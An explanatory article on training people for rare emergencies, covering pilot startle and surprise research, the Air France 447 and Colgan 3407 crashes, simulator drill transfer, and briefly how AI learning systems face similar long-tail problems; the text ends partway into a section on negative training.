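# How people are trained for rare emergencies, and whether AI systems can be prepared the same way

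## Why rare emergencies are hard to prepare for

Airline pilots, anaesthetists, nuclear reactor operators and firefighters train for emergencies that most of them will never meet. An airliner can lose thrust in every engine, or a patient under anaesthetic can react to a common drug with an uncontrolled fever. These are abnormal events, meaning failures or situations outside normal operation that require a response the operator seldom or never gives in routine work. Regulators and employers have built large training systems around them. Developers of automated systems, from driverless cars to programs that run software tools on a person's behalf, now face a similar problem because their systems rarely encounter, in ordinary work, the situations in which a mistake would do the most harm.

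Most skill at work comes from repetition with feedback. A short-haul pilot who lands a couple of hundred times a year can tell at once whether a landing was good and adjust the next one. Someone who faces an emergency once in a lifetime never gets to apply its lessons to another. People also form habits during the uneventful years. An operator who has silenced the same false alarm two hundred times will probably silence it again when the alarm is real.

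### The arithmetic of exposure

A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose that an event strikes at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and cut a span of *T* hours into *n* short slices. The chance of the event in any one slice is about *rT/n*, so the chance of getting through all of them without it is (1 − *rT/n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*rT*) as the slices get shorter. The chance of meeting the event at least once is the remainder:

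P = 1 − exp(−*rT*)

If an emergency happens once per million flight hours (an invented rate) and a pilot flies 15,000 hours in a career, *rT* is 0.015 and P is about 1.5%. To learn from experience in the usual sense, the pilot would have to meet the event twice, once to learn the lesson and once to use it, and the chance of that is about one in 9,000. A pilot would have to fly about 693,000 hours, or 46 careers, to have a 50% chance of meeting it at least once.

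But an airline whose aircraft fly a million hours a year would have one such event a year on average, though about 37% of years would pass without one and about 26% would bring two or more. If each aircraft carries two pilots, and each pilot flies 750 hours a year, the airline employs roughly 2,700 pilots. After twenty years, it would have about twenty cases on file, but only about forty of its pilots would have lived through one.

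Individuals therefore stay inexperienced while organisations accumulate cases, and much emergency training consists of teaching people what is in the organisation's records, which they would never learn otherwise. The calculation is simplified because it assumes a constant failure rate. Ice, birds, ageing parts and poor maintenance make failures cluster, so some pilots face much worse odds than 1.5% and others better. Organisations also lack experience of the rarest events. If an event occurs once in a hundred million hours, the same airline would wait a century on average for its first case, which is also why operating experience is such a slow way to prove that anything is reliable. The airline must instead rely on the pooled records of the whole industry or on what its engineers can imagine.

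### Drilled, disguised and unforeseen

Rarity is only part of the difficulty. Much also depends on whether the people who designed the training saw the event coming.

Some events are foreseen and drilled. Engine failure during take-off is the standard example. Designers know it can happen, the manufacturer has written a procedure for it, and pilots practise it in the simulator year after year.

Other events are foreseen but arrive in an unfamiliar form. In January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York, lost thrust in both engines and landed on the Hudson River. A procedure for double engine failure existed, but its writers had assumed that the crew would have far more height, and therefore far more time. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review funded by the US Federal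 Aviation Administration (FAA), cites the flight as a case in which pilots have to modify a procedure because it does not quite fit or they cannot finish it in time.

Some emergencies are ones that nobody has prepared for. In 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232 burst and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which move the aircraft's control surfaces. The manufacturer had thought losing all three was too unlikely to need a procedure. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines.

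Hancock and colleagues sort events by severity (normal, abnormal or emergency), frequency (common, uncommon or novel) and whether anyone expected them, which makes eighteen combinations. How often an event happens doesn't determine whether a pilot expects it. A pilot in a simulator check expects the engine to fail, although engine failures are rare, but a common event on an ordinary flight can surprise the same pilot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency reports in *Managing the Startle and Surprise Effect* that surprise is frequent in everyday operations, and concludes that training should carry over from one event to another instead of being tied to particular events.

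Whether an emergency is drilled, disguised or unforeseen depends more on the preparation than on the event, so an event can change class. After an unforeseen emergency, investigators publish a report, the manufacturer writes a procedure, and instructors add a scenario, so later crews drill what an earlier crew had to improvise. An industry is unlikely to eliminate unforeseen events this way, because there are so many possible combinations of failures. A machine with 100 parts that can each fail has 100 possible single failures, but 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Hancock and colleagues argue that "if this, then that" checklists have served well, but that the growing number of states an advanced aircraft can be in makes it impossible to list them all. They also expect the remaining events to become rarer and more individual as automation handles the ordinary faults, though they concede that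 nobody knows how frequent unanticipated events are now, or whether they are becoming more or less common.

### Training and rechecking the professionals

A new airline pilot first learns to fly, then qualifies on one model of aircraft (type training), and then returns to the simulator at fixed intervals throughout their career. This last stage is recurrent training, the practice and checks that licensed professionals must keep repeating. According to *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018), airlines have always included emergencies in all three stages.

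In Britain, the main recurrent test for pilots is the operator proficiency check. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) rule *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, a check is normally valid for six months, and pilots take it as members of a normal crew so that the examiner sees them working with a colleague. The CAA's guidance, *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, recommends that airlines cover all major failures of the aircraft's systems within any three-year period. At that rate, a pilot practises a given failure in the simulator six or seven times in twenty years, while a failure that occurs once in a million flight hours has a 1.5% chance of happening to that pilot in flight over the same period. Pilots also fly a line check, which the CAA's *GM1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* describes as a test of normal operation, separate from the checks that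 prepare crews for emergencies.

American captains follow a similar schedule. The federal rule in LegalFix's *§ 121.441* requires a proficiency check on their aircraft type within the past twelve months and either another check or an approved simulator course within the past six. A companion rule on the legal reprint site CustomsMobile also requires flight training every six months, though a proficiency check can replace it.

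Hancock and colleagues describe training sessions in which Shawn Pruchnicki and fellow researchers sat behind 17 business-jet crews during their yearly training in full-motion simulators. Each session lasted four hours, with a break in the middle. The crews spent part of it on manoeuvres that the FAA prescribes and part on a realistic flight in which something went wrong. They could choose the scenario, but did not know exactly what would happen or when. Some crews crashed. The researchers could not interview the pilots afterwards and had no details of their experience, so they could not say why some crews coped better than others. Two sessions of this length a year would give a pilot eight hours of such practice, about 1% of the 750 hours spent in the air.

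Anaesthetists' training is less structured than pilots'. They learn mostly at work, over years of supervised cases in the operating theatre. They practise for rare crises in simulator courses, where a team of doctors and nurses treats a computer-controlled mannequin whose heart stops or whose temperature climbs, and then discusses the case. David Gaba and colleagues at Stanford University developed the best-known of these courses around 1990, modelling it on airline training in teamwork. British doctors revalidate with the General Medical Council, normally every five years, based on annual appraisals. Unlike pilots' rechecks, revalidation does not require a simulator test of rare emergencies, so an anaesthetist can remain in good standing for decades without showing an examiner how he or she would handle a runaway fever.

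Reactor operators have the most detailed timetable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses an operator for six years, and only for a named plant. The August 2026 text of eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* requires operators to complete consecutive requalification programmes of at most 24 months each, with a written examination and an annual operating test in which they demonstrate the necessary actions. It also lists 27 things to practise. Twelve are annual, of which six are routine manoeuvres, such as starting up and shutting down, and six are losses, such as those of reactor coolant, electrical power or feedwater. The other fifteen, which include control rods that will not move and a break in the main steam line, follow a two-year cycle. Operators can use a simulator for anything they do not do at the plant. The NRC may instead approve a programme that the plant has developed by a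 "systems approach to training", which starts from an analysis of the tasks in the job.

The same regulations have a separate requirement for routine work, which doesn't count as practice for emergencies such as a loss of coolant. To keep a licence active, a power reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and after a lapse must complete 40 hours under supervision.

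The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (February 2026) listed the American regulations for operators among those under revision. In September, the Commission proposed changes that would allow more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The newer framework for advanced reactors, also in the eCFR, keeps the 24-month limit and makes the systems approach mandatory.

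### How a learning system gets its skill

A learning system is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers do not set by hand. It can learn from examples. The training procedure compares its output with a recorded answer, such as what a human driver did at a junction, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many millions of times. It can also learn by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, in which it acts in a simulated world, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Finally, a language model (a system trained on text) can follow a written procedure included in its input at the time of use, with no change to its parameters.

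The exposure arithmetic takes a different form for AI systems. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a situation that makes up one example in a million carries about a millionth of the weight. A system that gets only that situation wrong still scores 99.9999%. AI systems do have an advantage over the 2,700 pilots, because a developer can train one system on the pooled records of a whole fleet and copy it into every vehicle.

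How much pooling experience helps depends on how many kinds of rare situation exist. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together occur regularly. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and each occurs once per million hours on average. A driver or pilot would then meet one of them about every hundred hours. A 15,000-hour career would include about 150 such events, nearly all of different kinds, with perhaps one kind occurring twice. A fleet that covers a million hours a year would meet all but about 67 of the kinds in five years. A real long tail also includes kinds that are ten or a hundred times rarer, many of which the fleet would still not have met.

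Distribution shift is a separate problem in which the situations a system meets in use differ from those in its training. It can affect common situations as well as rare ones. The inputs may change while the right response stays the same, as when a driving system trained only on dry roads meets snow-covered lane markings. A familiar input may also call for a new response, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Emergencies tend to combine distribution shift with the long tail, because they are scarce in the training data and also change the conditions in which the system operates. For example, smoke may cover the camera, or a dead sensor may still output a plausible number.

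People have fairly few methods of preparing for rare emergencies, and most have a machine counterpart. Crews drill in simulators, and developers train systems on simulated emergencies. Crews read crisis checklists, and a language model can work from written instructions. Trainees study how the plant or aircraft works so they can reason when no procedure fits, and some automated systems use a model of their surroundings for the same purpose. People and machines can both learn from accidents that happened to others. People need refresher practice to keep what they have learned, and machines may need retraining. Machines can also hand the emergency to a person.

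## What sudden emergencies do to trained people

Pilots who carry out a procedure well in a simulator check often do it badly when the same failure happens without warning. Investigators tend to call this the "startle effect", and since 2015 European and American regulators have asked airlines to train for it. The phrase covers two reactions, which need different training.

### Startle and surprise

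Startle is an involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a bang or a violent lurch. The first measurable responses come within 10 to 20 milliseconds, according to Landman's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (2019). The eyes blink, the muscles of the face and neck contract, and the person stops what they were doing and looks for the threat. The body calms down if there is none, but if the threat is real, stress hormones keep the heart and lungs working hard.

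Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening. It is slower than startle and doesn't require a shock. For example, an autopilot that quietly does something odd can surprise a crew without startling them. Lightning can startle a crew even when they know they are flying through a thunderstorm.

Pilots should learn to calm themselves or get used to shocks if startle is the main problem, but they need practice in working out what is happening if the main problem is surprise. Landman's project began in 2015 under the title "Inducing startle response in flight crew", but its focus later moved to surprise.

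The newest measurements weakly suggest the opposite. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios alone in a moving simulator. As they flew, the pilots heard a number every two and a half seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. After each scenario they rated, from 1 to 5, their startle on statements such as "It made me physically flinch" and their surprise on statements such as "I did not see it coming". After the researchers adjusted for differences between pilots and between scenarios, each extra point of startle was associated with answers 49 milliseconds slower. Surprise had no significant effect of its own, and neither rating predicted how many answers were correct.

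This effect is small, since moving from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would delay an answer by about a fifth of a second. Even among pilots with equal startle ratings, an engine failure delayed answers by slightly more than that compared with a normal take-off. Lightning was the most startling of the eight events, yet pilots answered about as fast as they did during a normal take-off, and the disturbance soon passed. In the three scenarios where pilots had to struggle with the controls, answers stayed slow for all 28 seconds measured. Flying a damaged aircraft therefore seems to have taken more attention than the shock did.

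The result also doesn't show that surprise is harmless, because the clicking task measures how much attention a pilot has to spare, not whether the pilot has understood the failure. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much rethinking.

### From cue to action

Landman and four colleagues published a model of these reactions in 2017, and the thesis contains a slightly simplified version. In ordinary flight, a pilot notices a cue, judges what it means, acts, and watches the result, which supplies the next cue. A frame, the pilot's mental picture of the situation, guides this loop by directing attention and giving the cues their meaning. Expert chess players use frames to reproduce a position after a quick look, which they can do only if the position makes sense as part of a game.

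A pilot's frame guides where they look, so they can easily miss a faint cue that does not fit it. A frame can also change how people read an instrument. In two experiments, one in a simulator and one in the air, Landman gave non-pilots a false impression of which way the aircraft was banking, then asked them to level the wings using the artificial horizon. Some rolled the wrong way, too quickly for shock to be the cause.

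Something similar may have happened on Flash Airlines flight 604 in 2004. The captain had started a left turn, and the aircraft then rolled to the right too slowly for him to feel it. The captain sounded surprised when the first officer told him they were turning right, and he then rolled the aircraft further right until he lost control. Some of the investigating parties did not rule out other causes.

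When a mismatch is large enough to notice, the pilot has to explain it. The pilot may decide that he or she misread the cue and keep the frame, or may add detail to the frame so that the cue fits. If neither works, the pilot has to replace the frame, which is called reframing in the model. Reframing takes effort, and people tend to avoid it even when the evidence against their frame is strong.

In the model, startle affects the pilot through stress. A sudden, threatening cue raises stress, and so can realising that one no longer understands the situation. Stress reduces working memory and makes it harder to switch between tasks. It also draws the pilot's attention to whatever is most alarming and away from what matters most for the plan, and it makes the pilot favour simple, familiar explanations. Stress therefore makes it harder for the pilot to find a new frame when they need one.

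A pilot under this pressure may pick the explanation that comes to mind most easily. Near Brisbane in 2013, a Boeing 737 began to climb because of an autopilot setting, and the crew switched the setting off. Later the aircraft banked left because its rudder was slightly off centre. The crew blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise that it was not engaged. Other pilots find no explanation and respond to one cue at a time without a plan.

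Finally, trained people can take the wrong action. West Caribbean Airways flight 708 stalled in 2005. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The captain, who seems to have thought the engines had failed, raised it instead. He disregarded the stall warnings and two call-outs from the first officer. Landman finds no sign of severe startle in this case. Before the stall, the crew had asked controllers for a lower altitude without declaring an emergency.

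### An expected stall and a surprise one

It is easy to fit a model to past accidents because the analyst already knows how they ended, so an experiment is a harder test. In an earlier simulator study, 78% of pilots made errors recovering from an unexpected stall, even though they had practised the recovery many times. However, the study did not include an expected stall for comparison.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues briefed 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, on the FAA's recommended recovery procedure. The pilots then practised eight recoveries in a moving simulator and repeated the last one until they got it right. Afterwards, each pilot faced the same stall twice. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while, without the pilot's knowledge, the simulator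 moved the trim, which holds the nose at a set angle, towards nose-up.

The researchers told the pilot that one of the stalls was coming. Before the other, they said the stall exercises were over and a new part of the experiment, about illusions of movement, had begun. As that stall started, they asked the pilot to look down at a scale and rate how sick he felt. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first. The researchers then checked the simulator's records for four steps of the procedure.

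| Step | Pilots who did it in the expected stall | Pilots who did it in the surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the automatic throttle before using the controls | 11 of 20 (55%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Lower the nose before levelling the wings | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Respond promptly to the stall warning and avoid setting off another | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

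Of the 20 pilots, 14 completed fewer recovery steps in the surprise stall than in the expected one, six completed the same number, and none completed more. The largest drop was in lowering the nose first, which is the step that ends a stall.

The pilots' own ratings support the idea that surprise caused most of this. On a scale of 0 to 10, surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 and startle from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety did not differ significantly, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both stalls. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the coming task and had to switch.

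The size of the effect is uncertain. Pilots took 4.1 seconds to react to the surprise stall and 2.0 seconds to react to the expected one, but part of the delay must come from looking at the sickness scale, and that distraction may also have affected the later steps. Only about half the pilots completed most of the steps even when they knew the stall was coming, so the practice had not made them proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that better-drilled pilots might have coped better with the surprise. Every pilot recovered from both stalls, but they lost an average of 185 feet more altitude in the surprise one.

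Noise alone can delay pilots' actions. In a 2016 study by Wayne Martin and colleagues, recounted by Landman, pilots twice flew a missed approach, in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. One run included a fire alarm and the sound of an explosion. The noise did not change what the pilots had to do, but a third of them started the climb late in that run.

### Two crashes in 2009

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 traveling from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were flying when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 UTC, according to the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. The flight controls also changed to a mode with fewer protections against stalling.

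Almost at once, the co-pilot at the controls made large sidestick movements and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed and slowed down. From 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds while he kept the nose up. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was fully stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28. In the preceding four minutes and 23 seconds, nobody on the flight deck had clearly identified the stall.

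When airspeed readings become unreliable, the standard procedure is to set a known nose angle and engine power, which together give a safe speed. The co-pilots had practised this at low altitude, but according to the BEA they had never practised it, or flown by hand, at high altitude. The bureau also criticised recurrent training in general, because crews knew the exercises too well to practise reacting to the unexpected.

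Landman attributes the crew's long confusion to a wrong frame, or mistaken understanding of the situation. Pilots hear much more about the danger of flying too fast at high altitude than about stalling there, so the crew may have taken the shaking of the aircraft as a sign of excessive speed. Raising the nose is a reasonable response to excessive speed, but it makes a stall worse.

Colgan Air flight 3407, a twin-engined turboprop, crashed near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009. All 49 people on board died, as did one person on the ground. Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions*, sets out the last minute from the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB):

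- 60 seconds before impact, the situation was normal.
- At 30 seconds, the stick shaker started, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.
- At 27 seconds, the aircraft rolled left.
- At 21 seconds, it rolled right.
- At 10 seconds, it rolled right for the last time and the nose dropped.

The NTSB found that the captain had pulled the column back when it began to shake, when he needed to lower the nose. The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which reduced the wings' lift. Both had practised recovering at the first sign of a stall, but in exercises where they knew it was coming. The NTSB concluded that this training had not fully prepared them for an unexpected stall, or for one that had already developed.

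### Whether startle explains these crashes

The BEA wrote that startle "played a major role in the destabilisation of the flight path" of flight 447 and in how the pilots understood the situation. The NTSB judged the Colgan captain's movements to be consistent with startle and confusion, but its statement of the probable cause includes the movements and not startle.

Neither agency could measure startle, because flight recorders store control positions and flight deck sounds but not the pilots' pulse or muscle activity. Investigators usually infer startle from abrupt control movements, so using startle to explain those same movements is circular. Even a heart-rate recording might not have settled the question, since pilots' heart rates in the stall experiment rose just as much when they knew what was coming.

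The duration of startle is a better guide. Landman cites research from the 1960s and 1970s in which a startling stimulus disrupted pilots' tracking for at least 30 seconds. Gillen estimates that the loss of mental function lasts 30 to 90 seconds. Chen's lightning strike had a much shorter effect, although it did not require the pilots to do anything. Even if startle lasted 90 seconds, it could explain the first movements on flight 447 but not the minutes that followed, when the crew had time to reconsider and the stall warning had been sounding. Surprise fits those minutes better, because a wrong frame can last until somebody finds a better one.

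Colgan 3407 is harder to explain because the whole loss of control lasted about 30 seconds. Startle, surprise or poor training could each have led the pilot to pull back on the column. But the sequence had begun earlier, when both pilots failed to notice that the airspeed was falling. Startle cannot explain that failure, because it happened before the stick shaker went off.

It is also unclear how common these reactions are in accidents and incidents. Field and colleagues cite a 2004 search of three American databases in which 585 of 63,712 reports, just under 1%, involved startle or surprise. The true share may be higher, because the search could only find reports that described such a reaction.

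### Teaching pilots what to do after a shock

Several teams have designed short routines for pilots to run through after a shock, before they work on the failure. Michael Gillen, an airline captain, tested one on 40 two-pilot crews from a large American airline. Every second crew received a briefing and an hour of simulator practice in a series of call-outs: set the nose to the horizon, set the power to 80%, level the wings, analyse the problem and decide.

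Half the crews then flew a high-altitude scenario in which ice blocked the airspeed probes, much as on flight 447. The others were low on fuel when a landing-gear warning forced them to abandon their approach. Graders scored the crews from 1 to 5, with 3 meeting the FAA's standard for airline pilots. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) reports that trained crews averaged 3.72 in the high-altitude scenario and 3.70 in the low-fuel one, while untrained crews averaged 2.67 and 2.60. All the crews eventually recovered.

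A gain of more than a point on a five-point scale is large, but the study does not show that the call-outs caused it. The untrained crews did not get an extra hour in the simulator for other practice. The briefing also covered the nose angles and power settings to use in unusual events and how to keep track of time when fuel is low, which were the skills the two scenarios required. Gillen tested the crews soon after the training and recommended further research on how long the benefit lasts.

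A Dutch trial that also gave its comparison group practice found a drawback to teaching pilots a routine for handling startle and surprise. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) taught 12 airline pilots a routine with the initials COOL. The pilot calms down with a deep breath and relaxed shoulders, observes by reading out the basic instruments, outlines what the problem might be, and leads by making a plan and following it. Another 12 pilots heard the same talk about startle and surprise and flew the same practice scenarios without learning the routine. All 24 then flew four emergencies alone in a simulated light aircraft.

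The researchers scored each pilot on immediate flying, diagnosis and later decisions:

| What the researchers scored | Average share of criteria met with COOL | Average share met without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis of the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The pilots who had learned COOL made better plans. For example, after cargo broke loose and slid towards the tail, more of them climbed higher than required to give themselves a margin. But they were worse at controlling the aircraft in the first seconds. When a wing flap jammed, 8 of the 12 pilots who had learned COOL stopped the roll before it became excessive, compared with all 12 in the comparison group.

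Some pilots started the routine too early. In the cargo emergency, the researchers had usable recordings of eight COOL pilots whose aircraft pitched up too far, and five of them began reading out instruments before bringing the nose down. The researchers had told them beforehand that flying the aircraft came first. Landman and colleagues suggest that the wish to try a new technique may have contributed, and recommend a shorter routine that starts with a reminder to fly. The routine also did not reduce the pilots' anxiety, which was slightly higher than the other group's, though the difference could be chance.

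Decisions improved while diagnosis did not, possibly because the right precautions often did not depend on the cause. None of the 24 pilots worked out that the cargo had moved, but a pilot who noticed that the nose was hard to hold down could still decide to land without flaps. A routine like this may help crews act sensibly on a problem they have not understood, if they have time.

Of these trials, the one with the most training took place at the Dutch airline KLM, with funding from the European regulator. Field and colleagues borrowed the words "unload, roll, power", which KLM's pilots already used for recovering an aircraft from an unusual attitude. To unload, pilots push their backs into the seat, breathe slowly, tense and release their muscles, and ask their colleague by name how he or she is. They then say aloud what they see, hear, feel and smell without interpreting it, and only then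 decide what to do. The training took about three hours, split between a classroom and a simulator.

Forty-four volunteers, about half of them instructors, took part in a study of emergency training for pilots. Instructors watched 19 pilots in one emergency before any training and in a different one afterwards. The number who gathered information before interpreting it rose from 8 to 16, the only statistically significant improvement. The number who stayed calm fell from 17 to 15. Some of the new habits were already fading by the end of the session. Among all the pilots the instructors could assess, 71% used the breathing technique after the classroom lesson, but only 50% did in the last simulator test. The study had no untrained group, and the emergencies before and after training differed, so some of the change may have come from the scenarios or from practice.

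The pilots rated the course 8.3 out of 10, and 28 of the 44 said they would use the technique. Two months later, 18 of them answered a follow-up questionnaire. Nine had experienced a startling or surprising event since the course, and one of them had used the technique to deal with it. Seven respondents had used it in other circumstances and found it calming. Field and colleagues suggest that a single session was too short, and that flying with a colleague who had not taken the course did not help. They estimate that initial training for the 2,850 pilots at a large airline who are not course instructors would cost about €6.6 million, or €2,300 each. Lost working days account for more than half of this.

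Another airline used its regular simulator training to teach pilots a simpler method, which was to turn their heads slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot. Very few did so in the emergency that followed, and most had a low opinion of the method. Landman attributes this partly to how little explanation and practice the airline gave them. The thesis recommends practising any such routine in the simulator until pilots know when to use it, and varying the emergencies so that pilots have to work out what has gone wrong.

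## Simulator drills and how far they transfer

The advice to vary the emergencies conflicts with how airlines have usually run simulator sessions. In a typical drill, the crew know which failure to expect and practise it in the same form until they get it right. How well this prepares them depends on transfer, which is how far a skill practised in one setting, such as the simulator, works in another, such as the aircraft.

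### How a drill is built

The instructor chooses an event, such as an engine failure during take-off. In the briefing, the instructor goes through the procedure and usually says what will fail. The crew then fly the exercise, and the instructor triggers the failure from a control panel. Afterwards they discuss what happened, and if the crew did not meet the standard, the instructor resets the simulator to the runway and they repeat the exercise.

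The repetition stops when the crew reach a set standard. *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, a study for the FAA by Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, used such a standard. An instructor rated every stall recovery from 1 (excellent) to 6 (loss of control). Each pilot flew at least three recoveries and continued until two had earned a 3 or better. A recovery could still earn a 3 if the stall warning came back more than once, as long as the pilot took the right steps in the right order.

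Such a drill can transfer almost perfectly when the real emergency looks like the exercise. In *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming*, Ranaudo (2018) describes taking off from Cleveland in 1983 as a NASA pilot with 17 passengers. The right engine began to surge as the aircraft entered cloud, a few hundred feet up. He identified the failing engine, shut it down and landed on the other one in poor visibility. He says he reacted automatically, and credits his years of practicing for the same failure in simulators.

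### Why checks become predictable

Regulators want a pass to mean the same thing for every pilot, so they prescribe standard exercises rather than let one examiner set a mild failure and another a severe one. Simulator time is expensive, which favours exercises that examiners can set up quickly, and pilots who have taken a check can tell their colleagues what was in it. Airlines then have good reason to run training sessions in the same format as the check. Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and NTSB investigator, recalls in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* that the old stall exercises became so predictable that airline pilots "could all do them with aplomb".

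Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether pilots who handle drills with ease can also handle the same emergencies in unfamiliar forms. In their study, published in 2013, 18 working Boeing 747 pilots flew emergencies in a realistic 747 simulator. All 18 responded correctly to every emergency when it was presented as it is in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in forms they had not met in training. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarises the study in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

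The same pilots flew both versions, so a difference in ability between groups cannot explain the result. They knew the procedures and could carry them out. Geven attributes the result to ordinary drills, which don't give pilots practice in recognizing a failure. In a real emergency, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and choose a procedure before starting it. An instructor who announces the failure does all of this for the pilot. But the altered emergencies were unexpected as well as unfamiliar, so surprise may have caused some of the errors.

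### An experiment with varied practice

One possible remedy is variable practice, in which the type, timing and details of the problem change from run to run. In 2018, researchers in the Netherlands published a comparison of varied and predictable practice. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, and most had little experience with this kind of plane.

If one engine fails, such an aircraft yaws and rolls towards the dead engine. The pilot can hold it straight with the rudder and the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll, but these lose force as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they can no longer counter high power on the good engine. A pilot who adds power at that point, a natural reaction to being slow, makes the roll worse.

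Each pilot flew 14 practice runs in about 30 minutes: six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over the runway with a rudder fault and four with an engine failure. Pilots in the predictable group knew what would fail and how to respond. They flew all the take-offs first, then the passes with a rudder fault, then the passes with an engine failure, and few details changed between runs.

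The varied group flew the three exercises in alternating pairs of runs. Before the first run of each pair, the pilots knew only that something would go wrong. Before the second, the researchers told them what it would be and how to deal with it. The moment of failure changed between runs, as did details such as which engine failed and the wind direction. The varied group found the practice harder. They took longer to identify the rudder fault both times it came up, and the first engine failure on a low pass.

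All the pilots then flew a circuit at an unfamiliar airport with a shorter runway. During take-off, the right engine gradually lost more than half its power and the left one faltered for three seconds. The researchers told the pilots that both engines were unreliable but usable. As the pilots turned to fly back alongside the runway, the rudder lost 80% of its effect. They had practised dealing with uneven power, but nobody had shown them how to land in this condition. They could land by keeping the speed high or by descending steeply with little power. Reducing power on the stronger engine also helped.

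| Result in the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last part of the flight with the throttles set to counter the failure | 46% | 18% |
| How surprising pilots found the failures (1 to 5) | 2.50 | 3.10 |
| How easy they found them to understand (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |

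Eight pilots in the predictable group did not reach the runway; four landed somewhere else and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they lost roll control. If the type of practice made no difference, chance would produce a split as uneven as nine against two in only about one experiment in 180.

The researchers also checked whether the varied group had simply become used to surprises. In a separate test, the airspeed indicator read lower and lower after take-off while the aircraft flew normally. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups also did equally well, before and after practice, in a landing that tested their hand-flying. The varied practice therefore seems to have helped with a new problem that depended on the principle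 the pilots had practised. There is no sign that it made them better at emergencies in general, so an airline would still have to decide which principles to teach.

The groups were small. The pilots took the test soon after practising, so the advantage might not have lasted until their next session. Half an hour of practice was also too short to make anyone proficient. The varied group's practice combined less warning, a mixed order and changing details, so it is impossible to tell which of these helped. Three of its pilots had lost roll control during practice, which was also the main danger in the test, but the difference in landings remained statistically significant without them.

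### Why harder practice can transfer better

A pilot who practices the same exercise every time can succeed by repeating the same response. If the left engine always fails just as the aircraft leaves the ground, the pilot can learn to press the right pedal at that moment. When the side and timing of the failure change, that response no longer works, and the pilot has to learn how power, speed and roll affect one another. For a similar reason, developers who train machines in simulators vary the settings at random, a method called domain randomization.

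Mixing the exercises also makes the pilot choose between solutions. A pupil working through a page of division problems never has to decide whether to divide, which is why some mathematics teachers mix the problems. Mixing also separates repeats of the same fault, so the pilot has to work out the answer again each time.

Performance during a session is therefore a poor guide to what a crew has learned. An instructor watching the Dutch experiment would probably have preferred the predictable group, who identified the failures faster. But variation can come too early, before a pilot knows the basic procedure, and the researchers did not settle how much to use or when to introduce it. For a failure like Ranaudo's, where a pilot has only seconds to act and the right response hardly changes, there is still a good case for repeating the standard drill until it is automatic.

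### When a drill teaches the wrong response

Practice can also do harm by teaching a response that is wrong in the real situation. This is called negative training, and the best-known example is airline stall exercises before 2009.

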